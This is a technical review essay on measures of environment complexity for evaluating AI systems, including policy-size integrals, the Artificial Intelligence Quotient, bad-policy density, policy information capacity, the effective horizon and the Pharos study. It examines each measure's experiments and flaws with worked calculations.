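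In 2018, Pereyda and Holder looked for the smallest neural network that achieved 95% of the maximum score. They gave up this threshold in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems* because they saw no good reason to prefer one level over another. Instead, they added up the requirements for all levels. Pereyda (2023), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient*, a doctoral thesis, made complexity part of a broader measure of machine intelligence, and Pereyda and Holder published a journal article about it in December 2025. They define the complexity of an environment μ as

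C(μ) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> MDL(π<sub>min</sub><sup>V,μ</sup>) dV

Here V is a performance level between 0 and 1, π<sub>min</sub> is the smallest policy that reaches it, and MDL is that policy's minimum description length. The integral is the area under the curve of MDL plotted against V.

Suppose a 10-kilobyte policy is enough for any score up to 0.8 on one task, but higher scores need 100 kilobytes. Integrating the required size over scores from 0 to 1 gives the task a complexity of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 kilobytes. A second task needs 30 kilobytes for any score, so its complexity is 30 kilobytes. The first task is simpler at a score threshold of 0.8 and the second is simpler at 0.95, but their integrated complexities are almost equal.

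### From the integral to thirty bins

Nobody can calculate the smallest policy or its minimum description length, so Pereyda and Holder approximate both with trained neural networks:

1. They put the environments into one format. They convert image datasets to greyscale. For CartPole, they run a trained agent and save images of the game, labelled with the action that the agent chose.
2. They generate networks with random numbers of layers and nodes. These are convolutional for images and fully connected otherwise.
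3. They train each network for a fixed number of passes through the data, or until it stops improving, and record its score.
4. They divide the range of scores into thirty bins and keep the smallest network in each. A network's size in memory stands in for its minimum description length, on the assumption that all networks of the same type can be compressed by the same factor.
5. They fill an empty bin with the average of its two neighbours. If several bins in a row are empty, they extend a straight line from the others.
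6. They add up the sizes to get the area under the curve and normalise the result. In 2020, they did this by making the scores of all the environments add up to 1.

The 2025 paper also describes fitting a straight line to the networks' sizes and scores, the method used in 2020. A line through all the networks reflects their typical size rather than the smallest size that works, so the two procedures can give different results.

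The paper calls the result a practical lower bound on policy size within the range explored. It is an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful policy, because a smaller one may exist that was not generated.

If the scores add up to 1, each score also depends on which other environments are in the set. Adding a very complex environment would lower all the other scores, even though those environments had not changed. Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that they have no absolute scale and propose measuring a broad collection of environments to create one.

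### The experiments

Pereyda and Holder first ranked five environments: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CartPole. As they had expected, CIFAR-100 ranked as the most complex and CartPole as the least. The scores also agreed, within the margin of error, with an estimate based on entropy.

The entropy estimate contains a mistake. It adds the average entropy of a pixel and its immediate neighbours in each image to the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, which accounts for the labels. The 2020 and 2025 publications both give this logarithm as 3.32 bits for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, but the correct value is 6.64; 3.32 is the logarithm of 10. If the mistake is in the calculation and not only in the text, the estimate treats CIFAR-100 as if it had only 10 classes, and the published agreement may not hold once it is corrected.

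Even without the mistake, the agreement would be weak evidence. A pixel and its four neighbours have at most five different values, so their entropy, calculated in the usual way, is at most log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits. The labels contribute 1 bit for CartPole's two actions, 3.32 bits for the datasets with ten classes and 6.64 bits for CIFAR-100. The number of classes alone would therefore rank CartPole last and CIFAR-100 first.

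In the other experiments, they changed one property of an environment at a time:

| What changed | Range | Policy-size measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of CIFAR-100 classes | 10 to 100 | Rises, then flattens | Not reported |
| Force of each push in CartPole | 1 to 20 (normally 10) | Rises | Not reported |
| Gravity in CartPole | 180 to 360 (normally 9.8) | Rises | Falls |
| Noise in MNIST images | Increasing | Rises | Rises, then flattens |
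| Copies of the MNIST images | Increasing | Constant | Rises in proportion |

Pereyda and Holder trained 100 random networks on each CIFAR-100 subset. Part of the rise in measured complexity with the number of classes may come from the networks' design rather than the task. If a network has one output per class and its last hidden layer has 32 nodes, each extra class adds 33 parameters, so going from 10 to 100 classes adds 2,970 parameters before any training. Pereyda and Holder recognise a related problem in a later experiment, where even the smallest networks were large because they had so many inputs and outputs. They left this uncorrected to avoid introducing another bias.

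The gravity experiment is better evidence, since the numbers of inputs and outputs stay the same. It used networks of one to three layers and up to 32 nodes, trained for at most ten million steps at 21 levels of gravity. The measure rose roughly in a straight line as gravity increased. Entropy was estimated by recording 100 games by a trained agent, dividing each of the four variables into 30 bins, and adding up their entropies. The totals varied a lot but tended to fall, as in the 2023 framework. The gravity levels began at 180 because earlier work had found that agents' performance dropped only above that level, so the experiment doesn't show whether the measure stays flat between 9.8 and 180, where it should.

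The noise experiment separates the two measures less clearly, because both rise. In the text, Pereyda and Holder describe the increase in their measure as linear, but in the graph's caption they call it quadratic. They explain that moderate noise hardly affects accuracy on MNIST, but beyond a certain point accuracy falls quickly and only larger networks can make up for the loss.

In the duplication experiment, they added copies of the same 50,000 MNIST images to the dataset. Their measure stayed constant, which is an advantage over the dimensionality score of Doctor and colleagues, which rises with the number of images. The entropy grew only because they summed it over all the images. Kolmogorov complexity would hardly change, because an instruction to print everything twice takes only a few bits. The experiment is therefore an argument against summing entropies, and it doesn't support their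 conclusion that complexity shouldn't be judged by compressibility.

Pereyda and Holder treat agreement with entropy as support for their measure when they rank the five environments, but they treat disagreement with entropy as support when gravity or the number of copies changes.

The 2020 paper includes a test that does not involve entropy, in which a network had to decide which of two clusters each point belonged to. The measured complexity fell as the clusters moved apart, but stopped falling once their overlap was down to about 30%.

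### Other networks, other scores

The definition refers to the smallest of all policies, but each experiment covers only one family of networks, so the score can depend on the family. For example, rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would probably raise a dataset's score for convolutional networks, which rely on neighbouring pixels, but not for fully connected ones.

In 2020, Pereyda and Holder checked whether their results depended on the networks they had chosen. They compared each network's results on the five environments with the overall complexity scores, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of positive numbers are exactly proportional. The lowest value was 0.88, which they considered close to 1. But cosine similarity tends to be high for lists of positive numbers, even when they disagree. If the overall scores were 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, a network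 with the same result on all five environments would have a similarity of 0.94, and one with those scores in reverse order would have a similarity of 0.78.

The fixed training budget causes a different problem, because a small network may be able to represent a good policy but fail to find it in training. The measure then records a larger network than the task requires. In Garrido Merchán's experiment, a language model wrote the weights of a small network that played Nim perfectly without training, but a network of the same size might not learn Nim from examples. Pereyda and Holder argued in 2020 that the effort of finding a policy can be ignored if it is the same for all policies and environments. Training every network for the same number of passes through the data does not guarantee this, because that number may be more than enough for MNIST and too few for CIFAR-100.

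Small samples produce outliers. At a gravity of 300, two scores were far too high because no small network in the sample had performed well. In the experiment that varied the pushing force, each measurement used 15 samples from the pool of networks. If each sample was one network, at least half of the thirty bins were empty, and most of the curve came from interpolation. Larger samples would help but would take a lot more computing time, and the whole project had already used about 950,000 hours.

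Changing the rule for filling the bins would remove some outliers without any drawback. If the smallest network scoring about 0.5 has 2,000 parameters, but another with 1,000 scores 0.9, the measure uses 2,000 for the 0.5 level. Taking the smallest network that scores *at least* 0.5 would give 1,000.

Converting CartPole into images made it comparable with the datasets, but it also changed the task. The network now has to recognise the state of the game from an image and predict what another agent did, rather than balance a pole. A policy as short as "push towards the side to which the pole is leaning and falling" can keep the pole up for a long time, but may not match the other agent's choices when the pole is nearly upright and either push would work. The score also no longer reflects the consequences of mistakes. Two networks that each copy 95% of the actions get the same score, even if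 one network's mistakes would be harmless and the other's would make the pole fall.

The definition does not give a clear complexity for random labels. If someone shuffles the labels of CIFAR-10, no policy can score much above 10% on new images. If the integral covers only achievable scores, the dataset becomes almost trivial, because guessing the same class every time is as good as possible. If it runs from 0 to 1, the complexity is infinite or undefined, because no policy reaches the higher scores. If the policy has to reproduce the labels of the images it was trained on, it must store them, which takes about 200,000 bits for 60,000 random labels. The 2025 paper gives the integral both from 0 to 1 and between the lowest and highest achievable scores, so it does not establish which answer is right.

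### The Artificial Intelligence Quotient

Pereyda and Holder developed the measure as part of the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a framework for scoring agents that also uses the dissimilarity between environments. To compare two environments, they mix examples from both in different proportions, train a network on each mixture, and check how far its score departs from a straight line between its scores on the separate environments. The dissimilarity was 0.018 between MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.00017 between MNIST and itself.

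Each environment then becomes a point in a space. Its complexity determines its distance from the origin, and its dissimilarities to the other environments determine its direction. Each point's distance is multiplied by the agent's score in that environment, from 0 to 1, so a lower score puts the point closer to the origin. The AIQ is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the resulting points and the origin. An agent therefore raises its AIQ more by doing well in complex, dissimilar environments than by doing well in similar ones.

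They applied this to three-dimensional CartPole with 16 kinds of novelty from the DARPA programme. Here they trained the networks directly in the simulator, without converting the game into images. They used only the version of each novelty that the programme had graded as easy. Most had similar complexity, but a change in the cart's mass, a longer pole and extra balls that appear during the game scored higher. Tasks graded "easy" therefore differed in complexity even within one environment.

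In the same experiment, networks with a single layer had an AIQ of almost zero despite much higher average scores. Pereyda and Holder take this to mean that these networks do well only on easy or similar tasks. But part of the gap arises because AIQ is calculated as a volume. An agent that gets half of the maximum score on every task has an average of 0.5, but it has only a sixteenth of the maximum AIQ in four dimensions and about a thousandth in ten.

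## Hardness measures checked against trained agents

Pereyda and Holder's method requires training many networks to score one environment. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, researchers have proposed measures that require no training. Some use the results of random policies, and others use the structure of the state graph. Researchers have compared several of these measures with the performance of trained agents.

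### Guessing the weights

A simple way to probe a task is to fill a small neural network with random weights and let it play. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, did this on five control tasks. For each of three network designs they drew 10,000 sets of weights, and every network played 20 games without learning anything. If a share *p* of the networks solves the task, the chance that at least one of *N* networks solves it is

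1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

and it takes 1/*p* guesses on average to find one.

In CartPole, more than 3% of the networks with random weights and no hidden layer kept the pole up for over 195 of 200 steps on average. Finding such a network therefore takes about 33 guesses on average, and 100 guesses succeed 95% of the time. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms.

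The share of networks that do well depends on their design. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and a failed game scores −200. The best 0.1% of networks with two hidden layers and no bias connections averaged −149 or better. With bias connections, which feed each neuron a constant input, at least 99.9% of the networks never reached the goal.

Oller and colleagues chose to plot the whole distribution of results rather than report a single score. They left open how well such plots predict how learning algorithms perform.

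### The share of bad policies

Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Bad-Policy Density*, define a similar share without reference to networks. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so an environment with *S* states and *A* actions has A<sup>S</sup> of them. The bad-policy density is the fraction whose expected reward V<sup>π</sup>(s<sub>0</sub>) from the starting state s<sub>0</sub> is no higher than a threshold τ:

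BPD<sub>τ</sub> = (number of policies π with V<sup>π</sup>(s<sub>0</sub>) ≤ τ) / A<sup>S</sup>

Suppose an agent can go left or right in each of ten rooms, and succeeds only if it goes right in all of them. Then 1,023 of the 1,024 policies are bad, and the density is 0.999. With 20 rooms, it is 0.999999. Abel and colleagues expect most environments of interest to have densities close to 1, and suggest that a logarithm may distinguish them better.

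They describe the range from 0 to 1 as a universal scale that allows comparison without normalisation. But the density of any environment is 1 if τ is the highest possible reward and 0 if τ is below the lowest, so a comparison requires thresholds that mean the same in both environments. Setting τ at a fixed fraction of the reward range doesn't solve this. In a small grid world with a goal worth +1, Abel and colleagues added a lava pit worth −1, which extended the range downwards. When the agent's moves were reliable, few policies led into the lava, so nearly all of them beat any threshold in the lower half of the range, which made the task look trivially easy by this measure.

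The bad-policy density (BPD) determines how many random policies an agent would have to try before finding a good one, since the chance that *k* of them are all bad is BPD<sup>k</sup>. At a density of 0.99, an agent needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of success. The published bound mistakenly uses 1 − BPD instead of BPD, which would mean that agents solve harder tasks faster.

Calculating the density exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large environments. Estimating it by sampling works badly when almost every policy is bad. For the grid world, Abel and colleagues sampled 500 policies, which is too few to tell a density of 0.999 from one of 0.999999. They calculated densities only for small chains and grids and did not check them against trained agents.

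### How much the weights determine the score

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, measure how much a policy's weights θ determine its total reward *R* in a game. Policy information capacity (PIC) is the entropy of the rewards of all random policies together, minus the average entropy of the rewards of a single policy:

PIC = H(R) − average over θ of H(R | θ)

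If half of all policies always win and the other half always lose, H(R) is 1 bit. Knowing the policy then tells us the result, so PIC is also 1 bit. If every policy wins half its games by luck, PIC is 0. A high value is supposed to indicate an easy task, because changing the weights has a clear effect that an agent can learn from.

The variant for optimal behaviour, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), replaces the reward with a yes-or-no variable *O*. A game with reward *r* counts as optimal with probability

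exp((r − r<sub>max</sub>) / η)

which is 1 for the maximum reward r<sub>max</sub> and lower for anything less. The parameter η controls how quickly the probability falls, and Furuta and colleagues choose the value that makes POIC as large as possible. POIC is then H(O) minus the average of H(O | θ).

Both measures are 0 when every policy fails a task and also when every policy succeeds, because in either case the policy's weights don't affect the outcome. The hypothetical 500-step corridor where every action leads forward therefore scores 0 on both measures, the same as an impossible task.

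Furuta and colleagues tested the measures on 13 control tasks, from CartPole to a simulated humanoid. They ran 56,000 random networks of 56 kinds for 1,000 games each. For comparison, they averaged the results of 10 to 23 learning algorithms or settings on each task. They rescaled this average so that 0 was the worst result of any random policy and 1 was the best result of any policy.

| Measure | Correlation with the average score of trained agents |
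|---|---|
| POIC | 0.81 |
| Variance of random policies' rewards | 0.37 |
| PIC | −0.30 |
| Number of state variables | −0.43 |
| Length of the game | −0.45 |
| Number of action variables | −0.54 |

POIC did best by a wide margin. PIC's correlation was negative when it should have been positive, and it was weaker than the correlation for counting the action variables. Part of POIC's advantage comes from a few tasks with very high values. Comparing only the order of the 13 tasks gives POIC a correlation of 0.67.

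The comparison score used as "ground truth" is also flawed, because it depends partly on how badly a random policy can do. In the version of MountainCar where the agent chooses how hard to accelerate, 16 of the 23 algorithms and settings scored 0, the result of doing nothing. In the ordinary version, 20 of 23 reached the goal in at least some games. Yet the normalised score is higher for the first version, at 0.57 against 0.49. The first version deducts points for accelerating, so the worst random policies scored close to −100, and the 0 for doing nothing becomes about 0.5 after rescaling.

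### A robot arm with a known order of difficulty

Five years later, *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested both measures on tasks whose order of difficulty was known in advance. In these tasks, a simulated arm has to move its tip to a target. The arm has either one link of 1 metre, one link of 1.65 metres, or two links totalling 1.65 metres. If each joint angle is off by at most a small angle ε (in radians), the tip is off by at most ε, 1.65ε or 2.35ε metres respectively. The two-link arm also requires coordinating two joints.

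Each arm had two reward rules, making six tasks. The dense reward increases steadily as the tip approaches the target. The sparse reward is −1 at every step unless the tip is within 5 centimetres of the target.

Nkhumise and colleagues confirmed the expected order by training agents with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. With either reward rule, the agents learned to control the short arm fastest and the two-link arm slowest. With sparse rewards, SAC solved the two-link task only with an additional technique for learning from failed attempts.

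They then estimated both measures from 10,000 random policies, each of which played 500 games:

| Reward | Arm | PIC | POIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 0.0026 |
| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 0.0041 |
| Dense | Two links | 4.200 | 0.0007 |
| Sparse | One link, 1 m | 0.085 | 0.0020 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 0.0012 |
| Sparse | Two links | 0.046 | 0.0009 |

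Higher PIC and POIC values should mean easier tasks. With dense rewards, PIC ranks the three arms in the reverse of their true order of difficulty. POIC correctly ranks the two-link arm as hardest but swaps the other two. POIC also rates the two-link task as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, although the sparse version was much harder for the agents. With sparse rewards, both measures rank the three arms correctly.

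Nkhumise and colleagues give two explanations. First, random weights produce only a limited range of policies, and if good policies are rare, most in that range are bad. Second, training moves an agent through the space of policies, but the random sample is fixed, so the measures do not reflect how hard exploration is. However, they report that changing the network size or weight distribution did not affect their results, so the particular distribution does not seem to be the cause.

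The estimation method offers another explanation. The PIC calculation sorted the rewards into 100,000 bins. A policy that plays 500 games can fill at most 500 of them, so its estimated entropy cannot exceed ln 500 = 6.2, however unpredictable its rewards are. All the policies together play five million games and can fill nearly every bin. If the rewards spread evenly over 30,000 bins, H(R) is 10.3, and the estimated PIC would be about 4.1 even if the weights had no effect. All three dense values are close to that. The gap between 4.005 and 4.200 could arise because the two-link arm's rewards filled about 20% more bins.

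With sparse rewards, a 50-step game has only 51 possible results, so 500 games are enough to avoid this limit. The sparse-reward tasks are the ones PIC ranked correctly. The earlier tests of PIC had the same problem. With 1,000 games per policy, the limit on measured entropy is 6.9, and Furuta and colleagues report an average entropy of 6.8 for Pendulum, one of their 13 tasks.

Chance differences between policies also raise POIC's estimate, even though POIC does not use bins. With 500 games per policy, the estimate can be as high as about 1/(2 × 500) = 0.001 when the weights have no effect. Both values for the two-link arm are below 0.001, so they are weak evidence that POIC would rate the sparse version as easier without this bias. Nkhumise and colleagues resampled their data and found the differences between tasks highly significant, but resampling does not remove the bias.

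Sampling error cannot explain all of POIC's mistakes. Nkhumise and colleagues also tested the two-link arm with dense rewards and an obstacle in its way. SAC took longer to learn this task, and PIC correctly fell to 3.671, its lowest value on any dense-reward task. POIC rose to 0.021, which would make this the easiest task of all. A likely reason is that hitting the obstacle carries a 1,000-point penalty, so the weights mostly determine whether the arm hits it, and a policy can avoid the obstacle without getting near the target.

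The test is good at exposing errors because the tasks differ in only one or two respects. But all of them involve reaching for a target with at most two joints, and only results from SAC confirm their order. It is unclear how often the measures would fail on other kinds of task, or whether more games per policy would correct the ranking.

### Distances and gaps in the state graph

The other group of measures requires a complete state graph. The diameter is the longest journey between any two states, if the agent always takes the quickest route:

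D = max over s, s′ of (min over π of the expected number of steps from s to s′)

An empty 8-by-8 grid where the agent can move in four directions has a diameter of 14, the number of moves between opposite corners. The diameter reflects how hard it is to visit every state, but it doesn't depend on the agent's task. Moving the goal from the far corner to the square next to the start makes the task trivial but leaves the diameter at 14. In an environment with no way back, such as the 500-step corridor, the diameter is infinite unless the game restarts.

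Suboptimality gaps measure how costly mistakes are. The gap of an action *a* in state *s* is the difference between the best reward the agent can expect from that state, V\*(s), and the reward it can expect if it takes *a* first and acts perfectly afterwards, Q\*(s, a):

Δ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

Small gaps make it hard to identify the best action. Telling apart two noisy averages with a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ<sup>2</sup> attempts, and each wrong attempt loses Δ in reward, so the total loss grows like 1/Δ. The hardness measure is therefore the sum of 1/Δ over all suboptimal actions in all states. A gap of 0.5 adds 2 to the sum, and a gap of 0.01 adds 100. The sum also depends on the unit of reward, since multiplying every reward by ten divides the sum by ten.

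### How far an agent has to look ahead

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, base their measure on a simple learning algorithm for environments without randomness. At each step of the game, it does the following:

1. It tries every sequence of the next *k* actions.
2. After each sequence, it plays at random until the end of the game. It does this *m* times and averages the total reward.
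3. It permanently adopts the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

With *A* actions and games of *T* steps, this takes T<sup>2</sup> × A<sup>k</sup> × m steps of play in total. Writing *m* as a power of *A* turns this into T<sup>2</sup> × A<sup>H</sup>. The effective horizon is the smallest possible exponent:

H = min over k of (k + log<sub>A</sub> m<sub>k</sub>)

Here m<sub>k</sub> is the number of random continuations needed to find the best policy at least half the time.

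Two imaginary locks show that tasks with the same share of successful action sequences can have very different effective horizons. Each lock has two buttons, and only one sequence of 20 presses opens it, so the success share is about one in a million for both. One lock gives no reward until it opens. Random play after a correct first press almost never opens it, so the effective horizon is about 20. The other lock also gives a point for every correct press before the first mistake. A correct first press always earns at least one point and a wrong one earns none, so trying each button once is enough to identify the correct one. The effective horizon is therefore 1, and the algorithm needs only 20<sup>2</sup> × 2 = 800 steps. The horizon would still be 1 if the lock gave all the points at the end of the game, because random play always continues to the end.

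Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 environments without randomness: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the game collection Procgen, and 33 MiniGrid mazes. They cut games off after 10 to 200 steps and listed every state, in some cases tens of millions. They then trained agents for five million steps with DQN and with PPO, an algorithm that gradually makes successful actions more likely. PPO found the best policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

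For the environments that each algorithm solved, they compared the number of training steps it needed with the number that various formulas predict. These are the rank correlations:

| What the prediction is based on | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| How far ahead rewards affect the best choice | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 |
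| States × actions × game length | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The measures in the last two rows are among the weakest predictors, and they are close to the state-space and game-tree scores that Doctor and colleagues use for dimensionality. The effective horizon predicts each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results do. The correlation between the two algorithms' results is 0.77.

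The absolute predictions were less accurate, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives an upper bound of about 180 million training steps. Both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. The worst-case formula, based on the number of action sequences, gives about 10<sup>25</sup>.

The measure was less convincing when Laidlaw and colleagues changed only the rewards, adding intermediate rewards to the MiniGrid mazes in 77 ways that left the best policy unchanged. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the formula based on how far ahead rewards matter did better, at 0.70.

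The test also excludes much of what makes larger environments hard. Without randomness, an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of actions, so it doesn't have to cope with unfamiliar situations. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the effective horizon cannot account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states.

### The Pharos study

In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (September 2025), Conserva, Sasso and Rauber tested whether the diameter, the suboptimality gaps and the effective horizon together predict how well agents learn. They built a software library, Pharos, that can vary an environment and what the agent sees of it independently. Its four classes of environment are plain grids, frozen lakes (grids with holes to avoid), and simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout. The grids and lakes have fewer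 than 100 states, while the two games have millions.

The researchers trained DQN agents on many versions of each class, once with images and once with a state vector (a list of numbers such as object positions). They then fitted linear formulas to predict each agent's regret, which is how much less reward it earned during training than the best policy would have.

One formula for all four classes explained only 9% of the variation in regret, although it had a separate baseline for each class and an adjustment for images. With 84 versions and two kinds of observation, seven meaningless predictors would explain about 4% by chance. A separate formula for each class explained 65% overall, but the predictors that mattered differed:

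| Class | Variation explained | Statistically significant predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 96% | Diameter, gaps and effective horizon |
| Breakout | 92% | Gaps, and images or vector |
| Freeway | 67% | Images or vector |
| Plain grid | 42% | Diameter |

So the effect of a larger diameter on regret, for example, differed between classes. The 96% for frozen lakes is less impressive than it looks, because six versions with two kinds of observation give only 12 cases, in which four meaningless predictors would explain about 36% on average. It is also unclear why the kind of observation had no significant effect there, since the DQN agents' published rewards are at most 0.01 with images and between 0.71 and 0.98 with vectors.

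The result seems to conflict with the effective horizon's success across Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid, but the two studies differ in several ways. Laidlaw and colleagues predicted how long an agent took to find the best policy, and only where it succeeded, while Conserva and colleagues predicted the reward lost over a fixed training period. Two thirds of the Pharos versions also include random or randomly repeated actions, which the effective horizon was not designed to handle.

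### Pixels or numbers

Switching between images and vectors changed the agents' results, even though it leaves the state graph unchanged and so does not affect the diameter, the gaps or the effective horizon. In a 4×4 grid without randomness, DQN scored 1.00 with the vector and 0.10 with images. In one version of Breakout, it scored 34 with the vector and 50 with images. Conserva and colleagues suggest that the long vector needed to describe many objects may suit neural networks poorly, but they did not test this.

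They repeated the experiments with PPO and report a correlation of 0.81 with the DQN results, which they take as evidence that their findings do not depend on the algorithm. But in their tables, the effect of images does depend on the algorithm. In the ten versions of Freeway without randomness, DQN always scored higher with images, while PPO scored higher with the vector in nine. The study covers only four classes, two algorithms and linear formulas, so it cannot establish when images help or whether a more flexible formula would work across classes.

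A measure could take account of what the agent sees. Cao (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers should state complexity relative to the information available to a model, and report several numbers instead of one. One of them is the average uncertainty about the next observation, given the current one and the action:

average of H(X′ | X, A)

Here X is the current information, A is the action, and X′ is the next information. In Monopoly, the next card is certain under a model that includes the order of the deck and random under one that does not.

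If the images and vectors correspond one to one, the next image is as predictable as the next vector. This measure would then give both the same score, so it would not explain the Pharos results. Cao explicitly excludes how hard it is for a particular network to learn a predictable relationship, which probably made the difference for DQN and PPO.

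## What a comparison across domains would require

Comparing two environments by their scores requires knowing what each score counts. The table uses this quantity to group the scores that Doctor and colleagues published for their test environments. The dimensionality scores are base-10 logarithms, except for Iris.

| Measure | Environments and scores | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality: states | Tic-tac-toe 3, Qubic 30 | Boards with the right balance of marks |
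| | CartPole 6 (two dimensions), 24 (three) | Combinations of bins for positions, angles and speeds |
| | Monopoly 80 | Upper bound on combinations of places, owners, cash, mortgages and buildings, plus an allowance for the rest |
| | POGO 60.1 | Arrangements of everything in the task |
| | MNIST 9, CIFAR-10 11.67 | Pixels × channels × classes × pixel values × images |
| | Iris 150 × 5 | Flowers × columns of data |
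| Dimensionality: game tree | Tic-tac-toe 5, Qubic 34 | Orders in which players can fill 9 or 20 squares |
| | CartPole 30.4, 60.3 | Sequences of 1 to 100 pushes |
| | Monopoly about 130 (from the published branching factor and length) | Sequences of 120 dice results |
| | POGO 816.7 | Sequences of 500 actions |
| Dimensionality: game space | CartPole 14, 27 | Versions of the game × starting states |
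| | POGO 65.0 | States × longest game × actions |
| Sparsity | CartPole 0.117, 0.112 (raised gravity), 0.054 (three dimensions) | Share of push sequences that keep the pole up, in a simplified model |
| | CartPole 0.092, 0.097, 0.026 | Gini index of trained agents' scores |
| | Monopoly 0 to 0.25 | From the chance of reaching an arbitrary state to the chance of winning among four equal players |
| | POGO 4.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | Share of 13-action sequences that collect wood from one tree |
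| | MNIST 0.813 | Share of background pixels |
| | CIFAR-10 0.237, Iris 0.039 to 0.209 | Gini index of pixel brightness or of flower measurements |
| Diversity | Tic-tac-toe 0.396 | How evenly positions are spread over the stages of play |
| | Monopoly 0.52 to 1.0 | How evenly wins are spread over four players |
| | POGO 0.870 | How evenly a written description is spread over the elements of the task |
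| | CartPole 20.6, 17.6, 100.0 bits | Sum of the entropies of observed features under random play |
| | MNIST 0.090, CIFAR-10 0.925 | How evenly pixels are spread over 256 brightness levels |

Three names cover more than twenty different quantities, and some scores are missing. Tic-tac-toe and Qubic have no sparsity score because the calculation Doctor and colleagues had in mind needs a separate matrix for every position. Qubic and Iris have no diversity score.

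The case against comparing such scores across domains rests on four claims:

1. The same name covers different quantities, and some of them run in opposite directions.
2. Free choices, such as the width of the bins or the length of the game, can reverse a ranking.
3. Two environments can have the same structure and still differ in difficulty.
4. Three scores give no overall order until someone decides how much each one counts.

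The claims about names and free choices apply even to a single measure. The claim about structure matters only if the scores are meant to predict difficulty, and the claim about weights matters only if someone wants an overall ranking.

### One name, many quantities

Doctor and colleagues call both POGO and MNIST sparse, but in POGO a sparsity close to 0 means that success is extremely rare, while in MNIST a sparsity of 0.813 means that most of each image is background. If higher numbers mean more sparsity, MNIST is the sparsest environment in the table and POGO the least sparse, and the order is reversed if lower numbers mean more sparsity.

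The direction of the scores is easy to correct by using the share of action sequences that fail. POGO then scores almost exactly 1, three-dimensional CartPole 0.946, two-dimensional CartPole 0.883, MNIST 0.813 and CIFAR-10 0.237. However, this ranking still compares failed action sequences with black pixels.

Diversity has a similar problem. Doctor and colleagues sometimes treat more entropy as more diversity and sometimes place maximum diversity near an entropy of 0.5, so they read Monopoly's entropy of nearly 1.0 as high complexity and CIFAR-10's 0.925 as low diversity. If more entropy means more diversity, the order from most to least diverse is Monopoly with equal players, CIFAR-10, POGO, tic-tac-toe, MNIST. If values near 0.5 are the most diverse, the order is tic-tac-toe, POGO, MNIST, CIFAR-10, Monopoly.

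One way to compare domains is to apply the same definition to all of them. For sparsity, the best candidate is the share of action sequences that succeed. This definition works for CartPole and POGO's tree, and it would work for the board games and Monopoly once someone specified the opponents.

The definition can even be stretched to cover datasets, if choosing a label counts as an action. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have 10,000 test images and ten classes, so there are 10<sup>10,000</sup> ways to label either test set. If success means getting at least 90% right, the share of successful labellings is about 10<sup>−7,636</sup>. This figure depends only on the number of images, the number of classes and the pass mark, so it is the same for both datasets and would stay the same if someone shuffled the labels.

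If dimensionality were defined as the number of states reachable under the rules, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Iris would have no score, since no rules generate their contents. Doctor and colleagues accept such gaps in principle, writing that some components of complexity will not apply to some domains. This definition therefore works for games and control tasks but rules out the comparison with datasets, which was part of the original aim. Pereyda and Holder's policy size covers all of these domains with one definition, but it depends on a chosen class of agents.

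### Choices that reverse a ranking

Even with a single definition of complexity, the ranking of environments depends on how it is applied. Qubic scores 30 for states and three-dimensional CartPole with one ball scores 24, but making the bins ten times finer for all 16 of CartPole's variables would raise its score to 40. For game trees, Qubic scores 34 and two-dimensional CartPole scores 30.4, but a limit of 120 pushes instead of 100 would raise CartPole's score to 36.4. The choice of variables can also change the ranking. Monopoly's published score of 80 is above POGO's 60.1, but removing impossible combinations of cash and property lowers it to about 50, below POGO. Counting the order of the shuffled cards then raises it to about 76, above POGO again.

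Researchers could agree on conventions and publish them with every score. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues propose a common language that would make this easier in *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*. In this language, a task is a short program with separate parts for the starting values, the rules of change, the rewards, the end of the task, what the agent observes and what it controls. The size of a time step is an explicit variable, and the code shows any rounding of what the agent observes. Two groups that scored the same program would know which choices they shared. The paper only sketches the proposal and reports no experiments.

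Shared conventions make scores reproducible, but the scores still depend on how the environment is represented, for example as a board or as a camera image. Suppose an agent plays chess from a greyscale picture of the board, 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. A convention that counts every possible value of every observed variable gives the picture a score of 1,888. For the same game, that convention gives 71 when applied to the list of squares, and counting only legal positions gives 44.7.

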